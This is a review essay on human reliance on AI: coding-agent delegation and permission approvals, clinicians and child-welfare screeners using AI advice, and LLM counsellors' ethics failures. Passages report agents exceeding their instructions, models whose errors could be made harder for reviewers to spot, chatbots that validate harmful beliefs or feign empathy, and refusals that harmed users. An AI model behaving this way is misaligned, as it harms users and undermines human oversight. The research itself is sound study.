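The mismatch may come from what the scales cover. Their designers borrowed largely from clinical ideas of addiction and emotional attachment, so many of the statements are about distress, lost sleep or loss of control. One describes "an unbearable emptiness" when a chatbot distances itself. A student who can't begin an essay without ChatGPT could honestly disagree with all of these. None of the statements in the study was about whether the person could still do the task alone, although many participants worried about that.

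Alternatively, "dependent" may mean something milder in everyday speech than in a clinic. When Milton and colleagues asked which behaviours go with AI dependence, they encouraged the milder sense by pointing out that people are "dependent" on glasses to see, so that participants wouldn't assume all dependence was bad. Someone who needs a chatbot the way they need their glasses would call themselves dependent but deny relying on it too much, as the typical member of the dependent group did. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that the language of addiction can make ordinary chatbot use sound like an illness.

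The scales also worked better than the averages suggest. Agreement with "I rely too much on AI chatbots" correlated with self-described dependence at 0.44, compared with 0.53 for frequency of use, the best predictor the researchers found among habits of use. People's answers therefore ranked them roughly by how dependent they said they were, but nearly all of them scored low. A clinical scale should produce this pattern when most respondents are well, just as most people who say they are stressed don't have an anxiety disorder. The researchers had also dropped overlapping statements and altered some answer scales, so the scores may not be comparable with those in earlier studies.

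The everyday meaning of the word probably explains most of the mismatch, but it does not account for the participants who felt unable to make decisions or solve problems on their own. A scale to measure their experience would need questions that these scales lack.

Three of the study's six authors work at Microsoft, which sells chatbots, though the results are not very favorable to chatbots. Some participants came through an internal newsletter for interns, and interns at a technology company may use AI more, and feel more pressure to use it, than other people their age.

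### What engineers keep for themselves

Programmers now commonly review code written by AI instead of writing it themselves. A coding agent is an AI system that can read and edit a project's files, run commands and test the result over many steps without further instructions. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) is a study by the maker of one such agent, Claude Code, of its own staff. The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of internal Claude Code sessions. Respondents used Claude in 59 per cent of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

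The interviewees preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or dull. One sent throwaway code "straight to Claude" and kept the conceptually difficult problems. Another was less likely to use Claude the more excited they were about a task. Most still did the high-level design themselves and made the decisions that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organisation, but they expected to delegate more as models improved. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute.

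The staff had obvious reasons to speak well of Claude, and they did not answer anonymously: the first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name. They also had to remember how they had used AI a year earlier. Their estimate that Claude made them 50 per cent more productive deserves particular caution, since developers in a trial by the research organisation METR overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

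Developers elsewhere drew a similar boundary. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers use agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more. Twenty-six survey respondents considered agents suitable for tedious or repetitive tasks, and none disagreed. Only two considered them suitable for business logic and work that requires knowledge of the field, while 15 considered them unsuitable. For high-level planning, 13 considered them suitable and 23 unsuitable.

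The "vibe" in the title refers to vibe coding, in which a person trusts the AI's code instead of reviewing it carefully. But the developers whom Huang and colleagues observed typically gave the agent fewer than two steps per prompt, even when their plan had dozens. The survey respondents were probably keener on AI than most developers, because the researchers found them through AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

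Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found that the type of task explained little of how freely people delegated. Respondents rated how independently they let agents work in 11 activities, such as testing and documentation. Differences between developers explained 28 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities only 2 per cent. Neither explained the remaining 70 per cent.

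The interviewees may have described themselves accurately. They said they chose what to delegate by how easily they could verify the result, which depends on what they know as well as on the task. A list of activities can't capture that, because "testing" can include both a quick check of a web page and an examination of a payment system.

### The reviewer's day

One Anthropic engineer estimated that at least 70 per cent of their work had become reviewing and revising code. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) studied what such work involves. Nineteen experienced developers each brought a real task and worked on it with their usual agents for about 40 minutes, thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent.

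The researchers compared the diagrams with Sheridan's framework for people overseeing machines such as autopilots. In that framework, a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Coding agents take instructions in ordinary language, so developers taught the agent by giving it their plan. Reviewing finished work, which Sheridan had treated as part of monitoring, became a separate stage. One developer explained that a plan can't contain everything they want, so the agent guesses the rest, and the guesses become visible only in the result.

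The developers also described waiting, a stage that Sheridan's framework does not include. One used the time to plan the next job for another agent. Another said, "I just watch YouTube." Park and colleagues had shown participants the framework before the drawing began, which may have influenced how they divided up their work, but they could not have taken the waiting stage from it.

In 102 Reddit threads, the same researchers found some developers who let agents run for days, and others who had a second agent review the first one's code before they looked at it. The developers in 2025 had kept careful, step-by-step control. They differ too much from the developers on Reddit to measure a trend, though habits probably changed as the agents improved.

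Supervising AI agents is tiring, even for people who welcome their help. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent said agents had reduced their workload, but 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervisory activities as very or extremely demanding. The hardest activity was understanding code they hadn't written. About 69 per cent agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

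### Does delegating wear away the skill of reviewing?

Anthropic calls this worry the "paradox of supervision". Supervising Claude takes coding skill, and people who leave the coding to Claude may lose that skill. One interviewee in Anthropic's study was less concerned about being able to work without AI than about being able to use it safely. A security engineer remembered a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone experienced would have recognised as a problem. Other staff were relaxed about losing skills. One was sure theirs were fading but thought they could get them back if needed.

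Some of Huang and colleagues' observations show why the skill matters. Nine of their 13 developers used agents to write code within their own field, and all nine carefully reviewed every change. Three others, working outside their field, watched the agent's decisions and tested the program but did not necessarily read the code. People seem to review less deeply where they know less. This doesn't show that delegation reduced anyone's knowledge, since these three had never been experts in that work.

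There is also evidence that coding skill matters less than the engineers think. In a later study of logs from seven months of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. Knowledge of the subject helped, though experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. But Anthropic judged success by evidence such as passing tests or code that the user had saved to the project, so the security engineer's clever, dangerous solution could have counted as a success.

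No study here tested the same developers' ability to find faults before and after months of delegating, so the paradox is plausible but unconfirmed by this research. Some developers take precautions anyway. About half of those in Wu and colleagues' survey sometimes worked without an agent because they wanted to understand a problem or practise a skill. A developer on Reddit periodically rewrote one risky function by hand, "just to keep the map in my head".

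Yun and colleagues describe a remedy for teams. Ten junior engineers used an agent to fix a bug, and senior engineers then reviewed the juniors' prompts alongside their code. A reviewer who sees the prompts can tell whether the junior understood the bug or kept asking the agent until the bug disappeared. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that such reviews could become a formality.

### Approvals and interruptions

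Besides reviewing code, users decide what an agent may do while writing it. Claude Code long asked for permission by default before many of its actions, though users could let it proceed automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) used logs to track how these choices changed with experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reported. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5 to about 9 per cent, according to the same notes.

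These figures suggest that people stop checking each step in advance and instead watch for problems. Less reassuring explanations are also possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, on which agents go wrong more often. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Their most common reason, given by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34 per cent had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. So a rise in interruptions is better evidence of people steering the agent than of people guarding against dangerous actions. When nobody interrupts, the log looks the same whether the developer was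 reading every line or not paying attention.

Permission requests offer little protection if people approve them without checking. According to Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Anthropic was arguing for a default with less manual approval, and it acknowledged that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

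Even developers who checked an agent's code carefully were often lax about approving its actions. In the survey, 61 per cent of those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code is not enough, because an agent can delete data or read a file of passwords and leave no trace in the code. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. However, a quick approval can be sensible for a familiar command, and the survey did not record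 which approvals were of that kind.

### What benchmarks and logs each left out

A capability benchmark that scores finished code does not measure how easy the model is to supervise. About half of the developers in the survey had intervened because an agent changed more than they had asked for, and about half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. An AI developer could train a model to pass more tests while making its remaining mistakes harder for people to find. The dependence scales would not detect this, because an engineer who stays calm when Claude is unavailable but can no longer judge its code would score as independent.

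The logs showed changes that would have been hard to establish from interviews. In Anthropic's transcripts, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of about 10 in February 2025 to 21 in August. People sent a third fewer messages per session. The share of sessions that involved design or planning, which engineers said they kept for themselves, rose from 1 to 10 per cent. These engineers may have been handing over more of the design than they realised, or using Claude to criticise their own plans. Session counts can't distinguish the two, but an interviewer could ask the engineers about specific transcripts.

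Outsiders can rarely check such figures, because the company that sells the agent holds the logs. Anthropic (2026) has started linking survey answers to the same people's usage data. In August 2026 it also described a pilot project with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, in an appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*.

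## How do professionals decide whether to trust an AI's advice?

A programmer who doubts an agent's code can often run it to see whether it works. A radiologist who doubts a computer's reading of a scan may not learn for years which reading was correct, and a social worker who decides not to investigate a family may never learn whether that decision was right. Radiologists and social workers therefore have to decide how much to rely on the advice before anyone knows the outcome.

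In three field studies published between 2020 and 2022, researchers watched nurses, radiologists and child-welfare workers decide whether to trust an AI's advice. The tools, which were image classifiers and a statistical risk score, are now outdated, but much of what the researchers saw depended on the workplace.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can often save a patient's sight. Thailand has about 1,500 eye doctors for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics that were trying out a deep-learning system to detect the damage immediately.

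Without the system, nurses emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks and waited another week or two for the results. They could usually tell that an eye looked abnormal, but not how serious the damage was. Some hoped to learn from the system, or to use it to back up their readings when doctors dismissed them. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that the doctors "don't believe us."

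These nurses needed little persuading to trust the system, but it often gave them no answer. Its designers had set it to reject photographs below a certain quality, to avoid misreading them. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses who thought a rejected picture showed a healthy eye sometimes tried to retake or edit it. The system also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

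Rejecting a dark photograph is sensible if the aim is to avoid wrong readings, but it means the patient has to travel. Suppose a model rejects 20 of 100 patients' photographs and is 95 per cent accurate on the rest. Only 76 of the 100 patients go home with a correct result.

A larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested a deep-learning system in Thailand's national screening programme from December 2018 to March 2020. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7 per cent accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. The programme also referred 31.5 per cent of patients to a specialist, some for disease or poor vision and others because the system couldn't grade their images. A clinic manager would need to know how many patients were referred because of ungradable images, which can't be worked out from the accuracy figure.

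### Three radiology departments

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina did ten months of fieldwork in an American teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. They spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists, recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and carried out 33 interviews. Each of the three departments had its own AI tool, and in published tests all three had performed about as well as radiologists. The radiologists made their own judgement first and then opened the tool's result, which came without reasons. In every department, the tool's result differed from the radiologist's judgement in most cases.

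| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan in thin slices, with adjustable contrast | Eight mammogram images, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standards |
| AI's output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes around suspected cancers | An age in years and months |
| Usual response to a conflict | Investigate the spot, often revise the diagnosis | Glance at the spot and dismiss it | Look at the same X-ray again and keep the first answer |

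Only the lung specialists regularly used the tool's results in their diagnoses. They zoomed in on each marked spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked up older scans. When the tool marked three spots that one specialist had passed over, he examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his report. When the tool failed to load for another radiologist, she messaged and then phoned a technician before reluctantly writing her report without it.

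The breast specialists each read images from over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each case. Their tool marked a lot of harmless tissue, and over the years they had learned to "blow off" its marks. A clean result didn't help them either. One radiologist explained that if she had seen something worrying, she couldn't cancel a biopsy just because the tool hadn't marked the area.

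The bone-age specialists had looked forward to their tool because they considered the task simple pattern recognition. But their textbook gives one standard image per year of age, and they couldn't relate an answer like "11 years 8 months" to it. One radiologist estimated a child's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the tool's answer was closer to 10. She checked the X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer. The algorithm could have mapped the areas of the X-ray that most influenced its result, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

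Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that professionals investigate an AI's result when they expect it to reduce their uncertainty, have time, and have other rich evidence to check it against. This is plausible, but three departments are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. For example, the lung specialists had both the most flexible images and a tool they thought caught what they missed. The study also doesn't show that their patients did better, because the researchers had no data on long-term health outcomes. In one case, a woman was called back for a spot that the breast tool had not marked, and the second radiologist judged it benign. Following the tool might have spared her the visit, but this case doesn't show how many cancers radiologists would miss if they always followed it.

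The fieldwork revealed a difference between the departments that cheaper methods would probably have missed. Radiologists in all three departments opened the AI's results, so a usage log would have made all three adoptions look successful. All three departments were also well disposed towards AI, so a survey of attitudes would have found little difference between them.

### A two-year forecast for an immediate decision

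Screeners on the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gather the facts of each report and recommend whether the county should investigate, and a supervisor decides. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records about the people named in the report. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the score as an estimate of how likely it is that safety problems will be so serious that a judge orders the child removed from home within two years. If the score is 18 or higher, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the score and explains why in writing.

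*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) found only one study that had asked child-welfare workers about such tools. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours in 2021 observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Their stay was far shorter than the one at Urbanside, and they saw only 21 recommendations or decisions made with the score.

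The workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, so they asked callers whether there was food in the fridge and whether the parents were using drugs. The score instead predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. A supervisor complained that a teenager reported only for skipping school could get a high score because of the family's records, although truancy put nobody in danger. One screener pointed out that only the county can remove a child, so an investigation itself makes removal more likely. The county had deliberately chosen a long-term target because screeners might neglect long-term risk. Some workers accepted the idea but didn't know how to weigh a two-year forecast against what they had just heard on the phone.

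They also knew things the tool did not take into account. The tool had only a broad category for the allegation, such as "neglect", while the screener had spoken to the caller. In one case, the score seemed high because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, it was low because the records didn't include a visiting relative who might be dangerous. Separated parents sometimes reported each other repeatedly, and each report could push the score up.

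The county told its workers little about how the tool worked because it feared they would manipulate the inputs. The workers tried to figure it out themselves by betting on what the score would be and by running the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. Many of their guesses were right, but several workers believed that every extra person in a report raised the score, when extra children actually lowered it.

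Workers who distrusted the score sometimes followed it anyway. They knew that analysts met every month to discuss how often workers overrode it, and some agreed with high scores against their own judgement so that nobody could accuse them of not using the tool. Interviews alone would have missed the score's influence on one screener, who told the researchers that it had never changed their recommendation. During the observation, the same screener switched from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score, and explained, "I have to recommend it". The score was below the level at which investigation was the default.

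The risk of blame affected professionals differently in the two American workplaces. One lung specialist at Urbanside said she couldn't trust the machine that much because "you're still responsible", and she looked closely at every case. In Allegheny, workers were safer from blame if they followed the score. Lebovitz and colleagues speculate that making professionals explain why they overrule an AI could encourage them to investigate its results. Allegheny had such a rule for the highest scores, and its designers had hoped it would make people reflect. Workers found writing the explanations tedious, and Kawakami and colleagues think some agreed with the score partly to avoid it. Requiring workers to explain agreement too would at least remove that incentive, though it would add paperwork.

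### Did the workers or the tool narrow the racial gap?

Black children make up a disproportionate share of the children reported to the county, and before the county began using the tool, screeners were also more likely to send reports about them for investigation. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, combined the same fieldwork with county data. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy under which every score of 15 or more would trigger an investigation that nobody could overrule.

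| Share of reported children sent for investigation | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Score alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Workers went against the score in both directions and for both races. They declined to investigate 22.3 per cent of all Black children despite a high score, compared with 17.6 per cent of white children. They investigated 13.1 per cent of Black children despite a lower score. Cheng and colleagues give the corresponding figure for white children as 29.5 per cent in one place, but their totals imply about 19.5 per cent.

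The interviews suggest why the racial gap was smaller. Workers discounted scores that seemed to reflect a family's past contact with public services or the courts, and Black families have more such contact on average. Some workers consciously allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. Others did not have race in mind, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". This is a good use of mixed methods, but the interviews took place in 2021 and the decisions dated from 2016 to 2018, when workers had an earlier version of the tool. The researchers also showed workers the statistics before asking for their thoughts, which may have prompted them to find reasons for a result they had just seen.

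A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since children in one group may face more danger. The score alone was slightly more accurate than the workers, with 51.0 per cent of its decisions counted as correct compared with 46.5 per cent of theirs. But correctness was measured by whether a child was later reported again or removed from home, which is close to what the tool was trained to predict and is not what the workers were judging. The score does predict more than the county's own behaviour, however. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which children with higher scores on the later version of the tool also had more hospital stays for injuries.

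Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, give the tool more of the credit. They compared decisions before and after its introduction, using reports from 2010 to 2020, and found that it cut the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. They dismiss the comparison with the score alone as purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to run without people. Two of the three co-wrote the 2017 report on the tool's development, so they have a stake in its reputation.

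The two results are compatible. The gap was smaller when workers used the tool than it had been without the tool, and smaller than the score alone would have produced. Rittenhouse and colleagues have better evidence on whether the tool caused the improvement, since they checked that the trends for Black and white children had been similar beforehand. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the fall to the tool. The effect was concentrated among high-risk reports, where investigation was usually the default. The pressure that workers resented may therefore have helped reduce the gap, and the interviews could not have shown this.

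A randomised experiment by Grimon and Mills avoids part of the problem with the outcome measure. They gave some child-protection workers outside Allegheny access to a risk score, and Rittenhouse and colleagues report that children's hospital stays for injuries fell. An agency can't produce that outcome simply by opening more investigations. *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills's paper on the experiment, also found that access reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations of low-risk children. The finding on race may not carry over to Allegheny, where more than half of reports involve a Black child, because only about 4 per cent of the children involved with the agency in the experiment were Black.

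### What an agreement rate leaves out

Developers and managers often want to know whether people trust a system "appropriately", which usually means relying on its advice when the advice is right and not when it is wrong. The easiest thing to measure is how often people agree with the advice, but this can be badly misleading.

Suppose Maria and Ben each handle 100 yes-or-no cases with the same model, which is wrong in ten of them. Maria overrides the model in exactly those ten. Ben also overrides it ten times, but he picks the cases that arrive just before lunch and catches one error by luck.

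| | Maria | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Accepted correct advice (of 90) | 90 | 81 |
| Overrode wrong advice (of 10) | 10 | 1 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 100 | 82 |

Maria and Ben agree with the model equally often, but Maria gets more cases right than the 90 the model would have got alone, and Ben gets fewer. The middle two rows show this difference. Both would score the same against a target for the overall agreement rate, like the one Allegheny's workers thought they had to meet.

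Calculating those two rows requires knowing which decisions were correct, and in Allegheny what counts as correct is part of the dispute. A screener who closes a report because the child is safe tonight may be right about that and still count as wrong if a court removes the child 18 months later. It also helps to know what each worker thought before seeing the advice. If Maria would have made the same 100 decisions without the model, she didn't rely on it, however often her decisions matched its advice. This was visible at Urbanside because radiologists had to make their own judgments before seeing the AI's.

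Even with a perfect answer key, judging workers by outcomes alone can be unfair. Someone may override a score for a good reason and be unlucky, or accept a wrong score that nobody could have caught with the information available. Checking also takes time. Maria's record would be less impressive if she had spent an hour on each case, and a breast radiologist who has under three minutes can reasonably skip some of the tool's marks if it is usually wrong about them.

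For more than a year after launch, a software fault caused the Allegheny tool to show incorrect scores for some reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, which is better evidence of appropriate reliance than any agreement rate. The likely explanation, based on Kawakami and colleagues' observations, is that workers were checking scores against what callers had told them. The fault also complicates Cheng and colleagues' counts. They used the corrected scores, so some of the "overrides" in their data may be cases in which the worker agreed with the score on the screen.

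### When the adviser is a language model

The tools in these studies produced a mark, an age or a number. Applying the findings to language models involves some guesswork, because a language model can also process an account of a phone call and answer questions about its advice.

Language models should narrow the gap between what the worker knows and what the tool knows. A screener could tell a language model that the father is in jail, which the Allegheny tool gave them no good way to enter. But this helps only with facts the worker thinks to mention and has time to type. The radiologists complained that they got no reasons. A language model will explain why it flagged a spot, but the explanation may not describe what produced the result, and a busy doctor would have to check it too.

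Checking an AI's output still takes time, and many software developers already struggle to keep up with the code that agents write. What a model was trained to do can also still differ from what the user needs to make a decision. If the model's developers rewarded summaries that readers liked, a hospital may get discharge notes that read well but omit a detail the next doctor needs.

The radiologists at Urbanside had to form a view before they saw the AI's result. This safeguard may be hard to keep with a language model, which often writes the first draft, so the professional starts from its version. The professional then has no independent judgement to compare with the advice, and small edits replace overrides, which could be counted. An organisation could partly restore the safeguard by asking staff, in a random sample of cases, for a quick judgement before they see the draft.

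Frequent updates also make it harder to judge an AI's advice. At Urbanside, the tools stayed the same throughout the fieldwork because American regulators did not allow an approved system to keep learning. Allegheny's developers added information about the allegation to their model in 2018, but in 2021 some workers still believed this information made little or no difference to the score. People who learn a language model's weaknesses by using it could find their knowledge out of date within months.

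Researchers disagree about whether professionals should check each AI result. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue for clearly separating the roles of radiologists and AI, according to *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues for medical AI whose recommendations practitioners can understand and question. The lung specialists show how practitioners can do this when the images allow it. Separate roles would suit the breast specialists better, since they had no time to question the results, but the hospital would then have to decide who is responsible for a cancer that the software missed when working alone.

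## What does co-design add to asking people for their preferences?

Co-design gives people a chance to object to what a system will produce before anyone builds it. The radiologists at Urbanside wanted reasons that their tools didn't give, and Allegheny's screeners needed to know about risk that night, while their tool predicted risk over the next two years. Asking either group to rate outputs from 1 to 7 would not have revealed these problems, because both groups objected to the kind of output they were getting.

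Developers usually ask for preferences in narrower ways than co-design does. As a rater, the bookkeeper who told a chatbot about the row with her sister would see two replies and pick the better one. As a voter, she could propose or support a rule, such as "The AI should encourage people to talk to their friends". As a co-designer, she could say that she has no complaint about the replies, but ask for a chatbot that offers to draft a message to Jo for the morning.

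| | Rating outputs | Voting on rules | Co-design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The developer, who picks the prompts and replies | The organisers, who pick the topic and some first examples | Organisers and participants together |
| Who may change it | The developer | Participants, by adding rules in the set format | Participants, ideally at every stage |
| What the result can alter | Which replies the model favours | The written rules used in training | Features, purpose, or whether to build the system at all |

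Raters often use the developer's criteria too. According to *Desired behaviors*, a review of machine learning papers, annotators mostly judge replies by whether they are helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic researchers chose those three values in 2021 partly because they were "simple and memorable". *CALMA* (2025) distinguishes which values a model should attend to from where it should stand on each. People can answer the second question through ratings, but they need some control over the agenda to answer the first. Few real projects give them as much control as the last column of the table describes.

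### What counsellors and psychologists noticed

Cheeseburger Therapy is an online service where people chat by text with lay counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that helps clients question negative thoughts. After ChatGPT appeared, some of the counsellors began writing prompts to make language models lead sessions. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) observed seven of these counsellors for 18 months from May 2023, without intervening. The counsellors held 110 sessions with the models, playing the client and using problems from their own lives, and compared notes in 60 weekly meetings. When they found a fault, they edited the prompt. For instance, they could tell the model to ask about a user's values after the user shared a troubling thought.

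*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, reports that the counsellors eventually settled on a GPT-4 prompt they considered safe. To test it without risk to clients, the researchers took the clients' messages from 27 real sessions that the clients had agreed to publish, and had the model write the counsellor's side. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the results and found serious problems. The counsellors knew the system better than anyone, but they may have become used to its faults after 18 months of improving it.

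The researchers sorted both groups' comments into 41 codes and then reduced these to 15 risks, which they matched to professional codes of ethics.

| Theme | Risks |
|---|---|
| Adapting to the client | Applies one method rigidly; dismisses the client's experience |
| Working together | Talks too much; imposes solutions; validates unhealthy beliefs; wrongly blames clients for their distress |
| Deceptive empathy | Claims to understand or feel; poses as a companion |
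| Discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Safety | Relies on users to spot its errors; mishandles crises; ignores the limits of its competence; abandons the client |

Some of these risks would be hard for outsiders to guess. One counsellor found that the system often flagged messages about a female perpetrator as violations of its terms, but not similar messages about a man. Other counsellors noticed that they were correcting the model, which a client who had never seen good therapy could not do.

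The framework lists what can go wrong but doesn't estimate how often. The models range from GPT-3 to Claude 3 and Llama 3.2, so today's models may fail less often or in other ways. Human counsellors also made mistakes in the companion study, including too much small talk and some inappropriate self-disclosure. Using scripted clients to generate the sessions was another limitation, because they couldn't object when the model misunderstood them.

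### A supportive reply that fails the client

In one of the 27 sessions, a client wrote that she was a burden and that her father seemed to wish she had never been born. The model replied that she had shared "a very significant pain". It repeated both beliefs to her and added that this was a heavy burden to bear.

The reply is sympathetic when read by itself. It contains no insult or dangerous advice, so it would very probably pass a general test for harmful content. It would probably also score well on an empathy rating like Keeman and Keeman's, which rewards validation.

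All three psychologists thought the model had made things worse. A CBT therapist might well start by reflecting the client's feelings, but would then help her examine the belief, perhaps by asking what her father had actually said. The model supported the belief without questioning it. Iftikhar and colleagues class this as a breach of psychologists' duty to avoid harm under the American Psychological Association's code. The psychologists had only a transcript and couldn't know what the father was like, but not knowing would have given a therapist more reason to ask.

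A test that reads only the first reply can miss a large share of such failures. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) measured this with seven open-weight models, in scenarios about mental health support in China. Each scenario targeted a professional duty. These are the results for four of the eight groups of duties:

| Duty | Violation in the first reply | Violation later, if the first reply was clean | Violation at any point |
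|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, scope and referral | 15.4% | 54.6% | 61.6% |
| Confidentiality, privacy and records | 12.5% | 43.9% | 50.9% |
| Psychological testing and assessment | 24.3% | 68.6% | 76.2% |
| Informed consent, service arrangements and crises | 50.9% | 73.3% | 86.9% |

In the first row, the models broke a duty immediately in 15.4 per cent of cases. They broke one later in 54.6 per cent of the remaining cases, or about 46 per cent of all cases. A test that stopped after the first reply would have missed three-quarters of the conversations that went wrong. Models have more chances to fail in a longer conversation, including with real users, so this doesn't prove that they behave worse as a conversation goes on.

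### What people harmed by chatbots reported

Professionals who know a counsellor's duties to a client may still not know how the client feels the day after a bad conversation. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people in the United States who had experienced mental health problems and had been psychologically harmed by a conversation with an AI. It analysed 290 incidents, most involving ChatGPT, and sorted them into 19 AI behaviours, 21 kinds of harm and 15 kinds of context. About half the incidents had interfered with the person's daily life. Only people who reported a bad experience could take part, so the study can't show how common such experiences are.

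Refusals had harmed some participants. One asked a chatbot for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when it refused without properly explaining why. A safety test that counts refusals as safe would record that conversation as a success.

The same behaviour could also harm people in different ways. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with composite characters built from the survey answers. John, who is restless but coping, gets a harmful suggestion to express his anger directly, and starts to doubt the chatbot. Leah, who is struggling with her body image, is told to "regain discipline" and comes to physical harm. Someone rating the two suggestions without knowing about John or Leah would have little reason to rate the second as more dangerous.

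The researchers then held three one-hour workshops with seven members of a standing advisory board, who had all experienced mental health problems and represented larger communities. The board discussed the list of risks, chose the most important and proposed remedies for a fictional user called Alex. Its members wanted chatbots to ask questions before offering solutions, explain what they couldn't do, and help people find support they could access. The board had real influence over the recommendations, but the researchers had already drawn up the list and wrote Alex's story.

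### Rules from discussion and rules from votes

Two projects from 2024 asked people what rules a chatbot should follow. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes eight online focus groups that Google DeepMind ran with 44 Americans who were women, African American, Latino or Southeast Asian. Participants rated several invented conversations with a chatbot, then spent 90 minutes discussing them. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot says they are ineligible because they have worked in industry. One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell whether the user was eligible and referred them to someone who could. Two of the researchers turned such comments into 38 rules.

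Bergman and colleagues compared the community rules with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Rules about impartiality made up 21 per cent of the community set, 4 per cent of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Rules about avoiding harm made up 11 per cent of the community set, compared with 31 to 73 per cent of the developers' sets. Bergman and colleagues see this as evidence that communities and developers have different priorities.

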